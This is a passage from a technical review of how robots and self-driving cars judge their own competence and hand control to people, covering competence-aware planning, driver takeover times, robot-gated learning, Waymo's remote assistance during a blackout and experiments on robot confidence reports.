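The planner uses a model much like the doughnut truck's, but with penalties to minimize instead of rewards to maximize, and with the level of autonomy added. Each action pairs a maneuver with a level, such as "overtake, under supervision". Each state also records the level the vehicle has just been using. This lets the designers set a small penalty for switching levels, and it lets the planner account for how a driver who was already watching may react differently from one who wasn't.

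Two further components govern the choice of level. The autonomy profile lists the levels that the vehicle may use for each action in each state. The feedback profile gives the probability of each response from the person, namely approval, disapproval, an override or no response, and the software learns it from experience. If $o$ is the probability of an override, $T$ the vehicle's own transition model and $\tau$ the model of what happens when the person takes control, the planner predicts the result of a supervised manoeuvre as

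$$(1-o)\,T+o\,\tau .$$

When success is all or nothing, this gives a chance of success of $(1-o)p+oq$. The calculation assumes that, in a given state, the person is no more likely to intervene in attempts that would have failed than in others. A good supervisor would intervene more often in the attempts that would have failed, which would raise the chance of success.

In one of the simulations, the planner chooses between levels using a cost of 10 for driving by hand, 2 for answering a request for approval and 1 for supervising. An override adds 10 and a refusal adds 3. Leaving aside the cost of the manoeuvre itself, supervision has an average cost of $1+10o$, where $o$ is the chance of an override. If that chance is 30%, the average is 4, well below the 10 for handing over at the start. Asking first would average $2+0.3\times3=2.9$, but in the 30% of cases where the person refused, the vehicle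 would still be behind the truck and would have to do something else. If it then handed over, the average would rise to 5.9. The person should drive from the start only when the chance of an override is above 90%.

Basich and colleagues define a system's competence for an action as the optimal level of autonomy given a perfect prediction of how the person will respond. This differs from competence in the sense of how far a robot meets a standard, so "best level" is a clearer name for it here.

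### Moving between levels

A new vehicle doesn't know how its driver will respond, so it has to find the best level by trying. Letting it try anything would be dangerous. Basich and colleagues use a procedure that they call gated exploration:

1. The designers start with a cautious autonomy profile, for example one that allows overtaking only with approval or under supervision.
2. The vehicle drives at the permitted levels and updates its estimate of how the person will respond.
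3. From time to time the software picks a level next to one that is already permitted, favouring levels with a lower expected cost.
4. If the profile doesn't yet permit that level, the vehicle asks the person, and adds it only if the person agrees.

If the person would accept every level in the first profile, this procedure can never add one that they would reject. Basich and colleagues call this property level-safety. It depends on the person's judgment, so a driver who wrongly believes that the vehicle can overtake without seeing the oncoming lane will let it do so.

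They also prove that the system eventually uses the best level everywhere, because with enough responses the estimated feedback profile approaches the true one and further responses no longer help it plan. This requires that every combination of state and action keeps recurring and that the person's pattern of responses is stable. The vehicle must also be able to reach the best level one step at a time through levels that the person accepts. If it starts with no autonomy and the driver refuses to answer requests for approval, it can never advance to supervised driving, even if the driver would have been willing to supervise.

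Some limits on autonomy don't depend on anyone's chance of success. Basich and colleagues give the examples of a law against autonomous driving in school zones and an ethical rule against handing control to a drowsy driver. A competence-aware system can build such limits into the autonomy profile, whereas the threshold rule can account for them only if somebody assigns an enormous penalty to breaking them. The first premise is sound for choosing among the options these limits allow.

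### What the simulations found

Basich and colleagues tested the system on a simulated road map of Amherst, Massachusetts, with a random start and destination for each trip. At first the vehicle could drive unsupervised only on roads with nothing in the way. Software simulated the driver. Three versions followed their rules 80%, 90% or 100% of the time and otherwise responded at random. A fourth began at 60% and became more consistent with each trip, like a person getting to know the vehicle.

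With all four drivers, the system came to use the best level in every state it could reach. The driver who was 80% consistent had to give roughly twice as many responses as the others. On one fixed route, fewer than 40 responses brought the average cost well below that of a vehicle that always drove under supervision. The supervised vehicle learned nothing from interventions, so their number kept growing steadily.

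The vehicle also changed its routes. By the hundredth trip it was avoiding the town centre and the university, where pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads would often have required the driver's help. The threshold rule could not have produced this change, because it determines only who drives on a route, not which route the vehicle takes.

In a second simulation, the vehicle had to pass an obstacle by driving in the oncoming lane. Basich and colleagues left out verified autonomy because asking for approval from one second to the next could itself be dangerous. The system needed slightly more than 100 responses to find the best level in every state it could reach, partly because the conditions for unsupervised driving were stricter. The simulated person always completed the manoeuvre after taking over, which amounts to setting $q=1$.

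The comparison on the fixed route favours the system, because the other vehicle always used supervised driving and so was penalised for needing a driver to watch even on an empty road. Basich and colleagues didn't test the system against a vehicle that estimated its own chance of success and applied the threshold rule, which would have been harder to beat. Their simulated drivers also followed rules under which the best level was always either no autonomy or unsupervised autonomy. The two levels in between helped the system to learn, but once it had learned, it was choosing between the human and the vehicle as driver for each manoeuvre, just as it would under the threshold rule.

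### Adding what the person notices

A robot can learn from a person's responses only if its model includes whatever the person is responding to. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a delivery robot that asks permission to open closed doors and gets a "yes" half the time. The answers look random to the robot, but if it took the door's size into account, it might find that the person always approves light doors and always refuses heavy ones.

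To search for such features, their software looks for states in which it has plenty of responses but still can't predict the next one with confidence. It then checks which sensor readings not yet in its model are most closely related to the responses, and retrains the feedback profile with the best candidate. If predictions improve enough on responses held out of training, it adds the feature to the model.

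On a simulated campus, the robot at first considered only the traffic at crosswalks and whether doors were open. The simulated person also cared about visibility at the crosswalk, the weight of the door and whether it opened by pushing or pulling. Basich and colleagues added decoys, such as door colours that matched door size throughout one building. With random deliveries, the robot ignored the decoys, found the right features and came to use the best level in nearly every state. When it made the same delivery every time, it never discovered that visibility mattered, because it crossed only one crosswalk. A robot that couldn't add features did much worse on that delivery, using the best level in fewer than 40% of the states it visited despite receiving over 100 more responses from the person.

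In the 2022 obstacle-passing simulation, a vehicle that couldn't add features gave up control across a large part of its range, including conditions where the person would have let it drive. It couldn't distinguish these conditions from those where the person would have overridden it, so it chose the level that avoided overrides. After fewer than 50 responses, the vehicle that could add features used the best level in all or nearly all the states it visited.

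### Competence or trust?

These systems learn how a person reacts to the robot, and that reaction depends partly on the person. In Basich and colleagues' model, the system is "only as competent as the human authority believes it to be", and someone with a poor understanding of the vehicle can lower its competence.

In the Amherst simulation, the vehicle's model assumes that every manoeuvre at an intersection succeeds, but the simulated driver still takes over some of them, such as a right turn when the view is blocked, a pedestrian is present and another vehicle is waiting. Because the modelled success probability is $p=1$, the threshold rule would never hand over at an intersection. The competence-aware system learns that it should hand over in these cases, which counts as a success in the experiment.

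Another simulated driver, whom the researchers call "Cautious", has little trust in the vehicle in bad weather and won't let it drive at all on snowy nights. Weather has no effect on the vehicle in the simulation, but the system still adds weather to its model and learns to give up control in the snow. It reaches 100% on the researchers' measure because it learns exactly when the driver distrusts it.

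Basich and colleagues have a good reason for this design. A driver may know about black ice that the vehicle's sensors can't detect, and a vehicle that obeys the driver's override will stay off the ice without having to identify the reason for it. The vehicle also has to plan around the driver's likely interventions, whether or not they are justified. But the software records an override caused by black ice, which is evidence about $p$, the same way as one caused by nerves, which is evidence only about the driver.

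Real drivers' overrides depend on the driver as well as the vehicle. Basich and colleagues analysed data from two safety drivers in a prototype vehicle. Some features in the vehicle's model correlated with more overrides of a given type for one driver and fewer for the other. Most of the correlations were weak, with the largest at about 0.55. The researchers conclude that no single feedback model will fit everyone. The analysis was preliminary and covered only two people, but if overrides measured only the vehicle's ability, they should not differ so much between drivers.

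Distrust can also become self-confirming, as it can when a rule ties autonomy to trust. Basich and colleagues expect people's responses to settle as they watch the system perform, and they suggest an initial training period to help with this. But a driver who always takes the wheel in snow never sees how the system performs there, so the training would have to include some supervised autonomous driving in conditions the driver dislikes.

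Too much trust is more dangerous than too little, because a driver who is looking at a phone gives no response, just like one who is watching closely and approves of what the vehicle is doing. Trusting operators watch less, so high trust would itself reduce the number of overrides. In the Amherst simulation, the software could add unsupervised driving once the estimated chance of an override fell below 15%. If a driver would stop a certain manoeuvre every time they saw it but looked up only one time in ten, the override rate would be 10%, low enough to pass. A real vehicle would then ask for permission, and the driver would have to answer based on the same poor observation.

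Basich and colleagues avoid this problem in their published results by assuming that the operator understands the system well enough to prevent any action it can't perform successfully. In effect, this assumes that the operator's trust is accurate where it matters most. Such a competence-aware system therefore can't replace the operator's trust as the basis for control, because it learns partly from that trust.

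The researchers say they define competence through feedback partly to avoid an arbitrary threshold on some measure of performance. The threshold in the handoff rule isn't arbitrary in that sense, because it follows from $q$, $c$ and $L$. Those quantities are hard to measure, but the competence-aware planner needs similar ones. The simulation's designers chose its costs of 10, 3, 2 and 1, and different costs would have produced different best levels.

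A robot could record its own results as well as the person's responses. Runs that it finished under supervision would count towards $p$, and overrides would count towards the chance of an intervention. If the supervisor had stopped the worst runs, the finished ones would make the robot look better than it is, so engineers would also need to replay the interrupted runs in simulation or ask the supervisor why they stepped in. Basich and colleagues' system instead keeps the vehicle's own transition model fixed and learns only about the person, on the assumption that the model is good enough wherever the person lets the vehicle act.

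Later work by the group relaxes other assumptions. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) allows for operators whose behaviour changes during use, and keeps the same guarantee of convergence. The dissertation *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* describes this version as covering several operators who differ from one another, which could help to separate competence from trust. If one operator stops the vehicle on most snowy nights and another almost never does, the difference must come from the operators' trust or knowledge, since the vehicle is the same. The dissertation also considers feedback about what the person expects the system to do next. This suits a driver who brakes before a junction because of what they think is coming. The basic model would wrongly count that braking as a response to the present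 manoeuvre.

### Asking a person where the robot is competent

A robot can also ask a person whether it is competent. *Robotic self-assessment of competence* (Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx, 2020) describes a robot that searches a building for people. When it enters an unfamiliar kind of place, it asks a person whether it is competent there, then remembers the answer and applies it to places that look similar.

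A small neural network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and the software finds the remembered place whose numbers are closest. If $D$ is the distance to that place, the probability that the robot knows its surroundings is

$$P(\text{known})=e^{-D^2/S^2}.$$

The researchers set $S$ using a large public collection of photographs of places, so that a typical place and its nearest neighbour in the collection, such as a park and a forest, get a probability of about 0.5. At half that distance the probability is about 0.84, and at twice the distance about 0.06. If the probability is too low, the robot asks the person. Otherwise it reuses the person's answer for the nearest remembered place and attaches the probability, with a positive sign if the person said the robot was competent there and a negative sign if not.

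Burghouts and colleagues demonstrated the method on images that a robot had recorded while driving through an office building. At the start, in a corridor, the system had no prior knowledge, so it asked a person whether it was competent. The person said it was, because people standing there were easy to detect. The system didn't ask again until it reached a laboratory, where desks and chairs partly hid people who were sitting or leaning. The person said it wasn't competent there. On a second trip along the same route, the system recognized both kinds of place without asking.

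A second version starts with general statements from experts, such as that the robot isn't competent in nature, and uses the look of a place and the meanings of words to judge whether they apply there. If the robot enters a park, the software finds that the park looks somewhat like a forest and that "forest" is closely related to "nature", so it estimates the probability that the robot is incompetent there at around 0.5. For a computer desk, the estimate is close to zero. This lets engineers warn the robot about places it has never visited.

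The answer to this robot's question is closer to a measure of competence than an override is. A person who can see whether the robot has found everybody in the corridor is reporting a result, whereas a driver who takes the wheel may be expressing a preference. But the answer is still one person's opinion, and the robot applies it to every place that looks similar. The robot would probably ask again if smoke filled the corridor, because the image would change. If the people it was looking for were lying on the floor behind a cabinet, the corridor would look the same and the robot would assume that it was still competent.

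Its score can't serve as $p$ in the threshold rule either. A score of 0.84 means the place closely resembles one where somebody said yes. The robot might find 99% of the people there or only 80%, and a threshold of 0.90 would lead to opposite decisions in those two cases. To get $p$, the researchers would have to count how many people the robot found and missed in each kind of place. They report no such counts and no tests with users. They describe the demonstration as a first step towards a system in which people and robots learn from each other.

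## Whether the person can take over when asked

The argument's fourth premise is that a person who receives control can take it up and do better. In Basich and colleagues' simulations and Liu and colleagues' tests, software stood in for the person. Real operators start from a worse position than that software did, and the premise depends on the size of that difference.

An operator who is reading a message when the request arrives needs time to work out what is happening. If several robots ask at once, all but one have to wait. Over time, lack of practice also becomes a problem, because someone who drives by hand only on request does so rarely, and only in conditions the robot couldn't handle. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) refers to Bainbridge's 1983 idea of the "irony of automation", that automation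 can reduce people's attention and awareness while leaving them the tasks that are too subtle to automate.

### How quickly drivers take over

Most of the measurements come from conditionally automated driving, in which the car drives itself and the driver may do something else, but has to take over when the car reaches its limits. The driver's time budget is the time between the car's takeover request and when it stops driving. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on these takeovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10%.

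Takeover time varies with the driver's age, the traffic, what else the driver is doing and the form of the request. In an earlier analysis of 520 cases, which Liang and colleagues cite, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. The averages for real cars from four manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. In one simulator experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic, and a phone conversation added 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. In another, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds and older ones 4.33. Drivers watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual signal alone and 1.88 when a vibration came with it.

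The average takeover time is a poor guide to safety because a few drivers take much longer than the rest. Among young drivers who were reading, the times had a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If those times follow a log-normal distribution, a common skewed shape, about one such driver in twenty needs 7 seconds or more. A robot that gave everyone the average time would hand control to many people before they were ready.

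More warning helps, though drivers also take longer to respond. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) describes a simulator experiment with warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 10 seconds, and cites earlier evidence that each extra second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover time. At that rate, a driver who gets 10 seconds of warning instead of 4 takes over 1.2 to 1.8 seconds later but still has over 4 seconds more to deal with the hazard.

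Liang and colleagues report that short time budgets make drivers respond quickly but overreact, while longer ones lead to steadier driving and fewer accidents. Beyond a certain point, extra time stops helping. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues describe the relationship as an inverted U but don't quantify it, so they don't give a best budget. They suggest that the car should predict how long a given driver will need in a given situation and add a buffer.

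Experiments may also overestimate how well people take over. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant went through nine takeovers in a simulator, with three levels of traffic and three levels of memory-task difficulty. The request came 30 to 60 seconds after the car had started driving itself, whereas a remote operator might have been doing something else for an hour. A single session also can't show how much skills fade over months.

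These results mean that the timing of a robot's self-assessment matters as well as its accuracy. If a vehicle's confidence drops two seconds before it reaches a crater, the estimate may be correct but too late for most people to act on. A robot arm that can safely stop and wait doesn't have this problem, as long as someone eventually takes over.

### The example with a less reliable person

Suppose distraction and a late request reduce the person's chance of success in the running example from $q=0.95$ to $q=0.80$, while the robot's success rates and the penalty for a handoff stay the same. The threshold for handing over then falls from 0.90 to 0.75.

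| Who drives | Expected loss, $q=0.95$ | Expected loss, $q=0.80$ |
|---|---|---|
| The robot, always | $0.100L$ | $0.100L$ |
| The person, always | $0.100L$ | $0.250L$ |
| The person in every hard situation, the robot otherwise | $0.036L$ | $0.066L$ |
| The person in half the hard situations, the robot otherwise | $0.068L$ | $0.083L$ |
| The person in half the hard situations and a quarter of the easy ones, the robot otherwise | $0.084L$ | $0.129L$ |

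A perfect estimate still helps, but only about half as much as before. Using the imperfect estimate in the last row now gives a worse result than leaving the robot in control throughout.

The reason is that the two kinds of error have changed places. With the reliable person, a missed handoff cost four times as much as a false one. Now a missed handoff costs $0.42L-0.25L=0.17L$ and a false one costs $0.25L-0.02L=0.23L$. If the robot hands over a share $d$ of the hard situations and a share $f$ of the easy ones, the expected loss is

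$$0.10L-0.034\,d\,L+0.184\,f\,L .$$

With the reliable person, any signal that triggered handoffs more often in hard situations than in easy ones was better than none. Now the signal has to trigger them more than five times as often in hard situations, since $0.184/0.034\approx5.4$. When objects were in new places, the INSIGHT detector raised an alarm in 91% of failing attempts and about half of successful ones, a ratio below 2. Failed attempts aren't quite the same as hard situations, but this ratio is far below 5.4.

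If $q$ falls below 0.63, the robot should keep control even in the hard situations, because its own success rate there is $0.63-0.05=0.58$. A robot that is 80% confident should therefore hand over to an alert operator but keep control when the operator is distracted. No fixed alarm level suits both cases, however well calibrated the robot is. A self-assessment that covers only the robot can't establish that the fourth premise holds for this person at this moment. The robot also needs to estimate the operator's state, for example from where they are looking or how many other requests they have open.

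### Who should start the takeover

An operator who watches the robot continuously already knows the situation when a takeover becomes necessary, but can't do much else. Designers who let the robot decide when to call free the operator for other work but accept a lower $q$, because the operator is less prepared when the call comes.

In interactive imitation learning, a robot learns a task from a person's corrections, and either the person or the robot decides when the person should take over. In human-gated methods such as HG-DAgger (2019), the person watches and takes over when they expect a mistake. In robot-gated methods such as ThriftyDAgger (2021), the robot asks for help. A robot using ThriftyDAgger asks when it estimates that its uncertainty is high, and the method's designers specify in advance how often it should ask.

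Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, argue that uncertainty is a poor guide to when a person would step in. In one of their driving simulations, the car ahead suddenly turned right. The person saw a need to intervene, but the uncertainty estimate didn't predict the danger. Later, with a better-trained policy, the estimate triggered a request for help on a curve that the car could manage.

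Their alternative, AIM, learns when to ask from the person's own interventions:

1. For the first few runs, a person watches and takes over when necessary.
2. The software trains a network to give a score of −1 to the person's actions and +1 to any action of the robot's that differs from the person's by more than a set amount.
3. Temporal-difference learning spreads these scores to earlier moments, so that a score can rise before the mistake happens.
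4. From then on, the robot asks for help when the score of its next action exceeds a threshold, and takes control back once its own choice is close to the person's.

As the robot comes to act more like the person, the scores fall and the robot asks less often. Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency. Both methods are robot-gated, so the comparison shows that the rule for when to ask matters, but not that the robot should be the one to decide. AIM also needs a person to watch at first, since otherwise it has nothing to learn from. Its procedure takes the person's action at the same step where the robot asks, and so doesn't allow for the seconds that drivers need.

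Human-gated methods also burden the person. In the user study for *MILE* (2025), which tested a model of when people intervene, participants could take over a real robot whenever they chose and controlled it roughly 30–40% of the time. The model predicted interventions better than always predicting none, which would have been right more than half the time.

Some designs avoid a complete switch of control. *BlenDAgger* (2026) uses blended control to let people correct a robot arm. Its user study compared the method with HG-DAgger among 14 people who had little or no experience with robot arms. It measured workload and asked participants whether they knew when the robot needed correcting, whether they were willing to intervene and whether the robot helped them do so. These questions are useful for any handoff, because a person may be able to correct a robot but not know when to do it. Both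 methods rely on the person to notice that a correction is needed, so the study doesn't test whether the robot should have asked for help.

### Teleoperation where either side can switch

Under mixed-initiative control, both the operator and the robot can change the level of autonomy at any time. Chiou and colleagues compared it with human-initiative control, in which only the operator can. Twenty people, ten in each group, drove a simulated ground robot through a disaster site to a victim and back, five times each. They could steer with a joypad or click a point on the map and let the robot drive there.

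In each run, the researchers degraded the robot's driving once and the operator's once. For 30 seconds, false readings from the laser scanner disturbed the robot's navigation. For another 30 seconds, the operator had to judge whether pairs of rotated shapes were identical and was told to put this ahead of driving. The better driver therefore changed during the run, and for part of it the operator was in no state to take over.

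The mixed-initiative software deals with this by measuring the robot's actual progress, whoever is driving. It compares the robot's movement towards its goal with what an ideal planner would achieve, and switches control when the gap suggests that the other driver would do better. The researchers set it up using data from earlier experiments on when operators' switches had helped. The software can therefore take control from a struggling operator as well as hand it over. An assessment of the robot's competence alone would give no reason to take control from the operator.

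Operators accepted this. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average trust in the robot was 4.71 with mixed initiative and 4.39 without, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the mixed-initiative group, trust rose from 4.6 in the first run to 4.9 in the last, and the operators' sense that they and the robot understood each other rose from 4.15 to 4.8. The changes in the other group weren't significant. Both groups left the robot driving nearly 80% of the time.

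The results for workload and performance are less direct. With mixed initiative, operators who felt that they and the robot understood each other better finished faster and made fewer switches themselves. With human initiative, less confident operators reported a higher workload, but this link didn't appear in the mixed-initiative group. Chiou and colleagues suggest that the robot's help with switching reduced the workload of less confident operators, though they accept that a heavy workload might equally have lowered people's confidence. This is weak evidence, because each group had only ten people and many correlations were tested. It doesn't show that mixed initiative produced faster runs or a lower average workload than human initiative.

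In *An Analysis of Human-Robot Information Streams to Inform Dynamic Autonomy Allocation*, Miller, Gebrekristos and colleagues (2021) studied which information predicts a switch in a robotic wheelchair's level of assistance. Sixteen people drove through obstacle courses while responding to faulty gauges on a tablet. Depending on the level, the wheelchair obeyed the joystick fully, stopped before collisions, or blended the person's commands with its own. Participants could ask aloud for more or less assistance. The software also added assistance after three seconds close to an obstacle and removed it after three seconds clear of one, but the person's request always took priority. The level changed about 11 times in an average run.

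The most informative signals came from the interaction between the person and the planner, such as how far their commands differed. Adding information about the surroundings improved the predictions only slightly, which is surprising because the software's own switches depended only on the distance to an obstacle. A conflict between their commands may be a useful warning that one of them has misjudged the situation, but it doesn't show which one. The signals also predict when people switch, which may differ from when they should.

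### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses robot-triggered handoff on a large scale. A car that needs help sends a specific question to a remote assistant, who replies with advice that the car can use or reject. The assistants don't drive the cars, and according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they don't monitor the cars continuously either. In February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars.

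The assistants' advice can be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies the senator's office questioned, including Waymo, refused to say how often their staff help the cars, so outsiders cannot estimate $q$ for remote assistance.

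On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published days later, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and that delayed replies in some cases added to congestion.

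Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble at first. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and replies slowed down. Some cars stood at dark intersections, waiting for an answer. The company suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

During those eleven hours, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as traffic jams and other drivers' behaviour, and doesn't say how many were due to waiting for an assistant. Waymo has therefore confirmed that a surge of confirmation requests caused some of the stops, but not that it caused all of them. The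 San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently confusing stops with cars.

SFCTA reports that Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. According to The Voice of San Francisco, city staff called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

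Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Such a failure can develop even if every request is sensible. Suppose that ten assistants can each answer two questions a minute. They can keep up with 15 questions a minute, but at 25 the backlog grows by five a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait five minutes for a reply. A backlog like this grows whenever requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Here, the cars lost confidence for the same reason at the same time, so the average number of requests on an ordinary day did not show how many staff would be needed.

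The handoff cost $c$ in the threshold rule therefore depends on how many other robots are asking. If a long wait raises $c$ from 5% to 25% of the loss from a failure, the threshold for an operator with $q=0.95$ drops from 0.90 to 0.70, and a car that is 80% confident should proceed without asking. A car too unsure to proceed would do better to pull over than to wait in the intersection. The order of replies also matters. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam might have required freeing particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each request separately.

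Waymo's changes mostly reduce how often its cars need to ask for confirmation. The company said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. By the end of January it could mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and cuts the number of requests. It had also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so staff can respond sooner. At a city hearing in March, its representatives said they had also created a system for prioritizing problems and increased training for hotline staff. They wouldn't say when the company would have more capacity to respond.

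When a car asks for help less often, it relies more on its own judgment. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, where the rule for a four-way stop doesn't apply. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes a later recall, by software update, over how the cars handled closed freeway lanes and intersections under manual control. Hogan doesn't connect the recall with the changes that followed the blackout. But an assistant, if asked in time, might prevent a car from confidently driving past a police officer's signal.

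## What operators do when the robot reports its confidence

When a robot's confidence drops, it can display its confidence level and let the operator decide who drives, rather than stopping or calling for help. The Colorado group assumes this arrangement in most of its work.

An operator can make a poor handoff decision even when the robot assesses itself well. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* divides the exchange into four stages, in which the robot assesses itself, the robot communicates the result, the person comes to understand it, and the robot models the person's intentions and values. An operator may misread the phrase "fair confidence", or may read it correctly and still give control to the less capable driver. Even a perfectly calibrated score therefore needs testing with people.

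### The grid-world experiment

Conlon and colleagues ran such a test in 2022 with 155 people aged 23 to 77, recruited online. Each participant supervised a simulated robot crossing a grid about 30 squares long and 8 wide. A map showed the goal, the ground already explored and any obstacles near the robot; the rest was dark. Participants could switch between manual and automatic control at any time, or abort the mission.

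The researchers varied what participants read above the map at the start of a task:

- An informed report gave a phrase from "very bad" to "very good" that reflected the robot's outcome score for that map. A typical one read "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal".
- A random report had the same wording, but the software drew the phrase at random, to imitate a robot that assesses itself badly.
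- With an absent report, participants saw no statement of confidence.

Everyone did some tasks without reports and some with them. The researchers randomly assigned each person to informed or random reports and didn't tell them which. They also gave each person either a good driver, which always followed the best plan, or a bad one, which moved at random half the time. Participants attempted 1,237 tasks and filled in a trust questionnaire after every four, so each person probably did four tasks with reports and four without.

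The payment scheme made aborting a real option. Under Conlon and colleagues' scoring rules, a participant who aborted lost 3 of the 5 points available for the task. A participant who drove 30 steps by hand, roughly the length of the grid, also lost 3 points, so either choice left at most 2. Letting the robot drive all the way averaged more than that if its risk of failure was below 60%, because $5\times(1-0.6)=2$. Taking over for one short dangerous stretch could be better still, but the report gave little help with that because it covered the whole route and didn't show where the danger was.

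### Who drove

To measure how participants used the reports, Conlon and colleagues counted moves and calculated what they call the control proportion:

$$\text{control proportion}=\frac{a_{\text{robot}}-a_{\text{participant}}}{a_{\text{robot}}+a_{\text{participant}}},$$

where $a_{\text{robot}}$ is the number of moves the robot made in automatic control and $a_{\text{participant}}$ is the number the participant made by hand. The result is 1 if the robot drove throughout and −1 if the participant did. If the robot made 24 moves and the participant 6, it is $(24-6)/30=0.6$.

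The researchers treat the control proportion as an objective measure of trust. In Lee and See's terms, it measures reliance.

Participants left significantly more of the driving to the robot when it reported fair, good or very good confidence than when it reported bad or very bad confidence. The researchers found no significant difference between the two lowest phrases or among the three highest, so participants seem to have treated the five phrases more like two levels, low and high. Among informed reports alone, participants again left more of the driving to the robot after high reports than after low ones.

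Participants let the robot do some of the driving even after it reported low confidence. Conlon and colleagues suggest looking for a bias towards automation. The scoring could also explain this, because each automatic step saved a tenth of a point. It therefore made sense to let the robot drive wherever the map showed clear ground, whatever its confidence in the whole route.

The control proportion doesn't capture this kind of judgment because it doesn't record where each party drove. Suppose the robot makes 20 moves and the participant 10. The result is 0.33 whether the participant steers past the craters or drives on empty ground and leaves the craters to the robot. Early failures also distort the measure. If the robot falls into a crater on its fifth automatic move, the control proportion is 1, even if the participant was about to take over. The measure therefore shows that participants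 responded to the reports, but not that they took over in the right places.

Participants also tended to follow the report regardless of its accuracy. Conlon and colleagues conclude that accurate self-assessment is important. The participants had little reason to doubt the reports, because they could see little of the map, they had only a few tasks in which to compare reports with results, and nobody had told them that some reports were random. An operator who worked for months with a robot that gave random reports might learn to ignore them.

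### Failures, aborted missions and trust

Participants had fewer failures with informed reports than with no report. They also aborted more missions when they had a report. The researchers suggest this may be because the report gave them an idea of how hard the task was. Aborting saves 2 points that a failure would lose, but it wastes the mission if the robot or the participant would have finished it.

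The statistical test compared the mix of successes, failures and aborts, so it doesn't show how many of the avoided failures became successes. Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate and give a Cramér's V of 0.22, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. Their chi-squared value of 19.8 over 904 tasks implies a smaller V, $\sqrt{19.8/904}\approx0.15$. The test also treats the tasks as independent, although each person did several tasks, which can make the result look more certain than it is.

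More importantly, the researchers didn't compare the number of failures under informed reports with the number under random ones. Any statement about confidence might make participants more careful by reminding them that the robot can fail. Comparing informed reports with no report can't separate the effect of that reminder from the effect of the information. If informed reports led to fewer failures than random ones, the difference would have to come from the information in the reports.

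The design may also have understated the benefit of informed reports. As Conlon and colleagues describe the calculation, the simulations behind those reports always used the best plan. The bad driver ignored that plan half the time and moved at random, so even the informed reports about it were probably too confident. Reports that accounted for the random moves might have prevented more failures.

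The evidence on trust is weaker. Participants rated the robot's reliability and capability slightly higher with informed reports than with none, but neither difference was statistically significant ($p=0.06$ for capability and $p=0.25$ for reliability), even with a one-sided test for an increase, which makes significance easier to reach. The quality of the robot's driving had a much larger effect, with the good driver rated about one standard deviation higher than the bad one. Conlon and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire measured opinions of the robot's driving rather than of how well it judged itself.

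A second paper from later the same year, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), reports that the robot's self-assessments improved performance, led to informed choices of autonomy level and increased trust. The project's page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, lists both papers as products of the same study of 155 people, so they do not independently confirm each other. The second paper's claim of increased trust has to be read alongside the non-significant differences in the first.

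### Better choices, higher trust and obedience

A robot's confidence report can change who drives in several ways that are easy to confuse in experiments. It may help the operator choose the better driver for the situation. It may raise the operator's trust in general, so that the robot drives more in every situation. Or the operator may follow the display without considering whether it is right, taking over when the reported confidence is low and letting the robot drive when it is high.

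Operators' responses support using self-assessment as a basis for handing off control only when their choices improve. In the running example of easy and hard situations, a signal reduced losses only if it triggered handoffs more often in the hard ones. If operators simply trust the robot more, they take over less often in both, which helps if they had been taking over too often and hurts if they had been taking over too rarely. If they obey every report, their decisions are only as good as the robot's judgment. An experiment that shows them switching on cue then shows that the display is persuasive, but not whether the robot's estimates are accurate.

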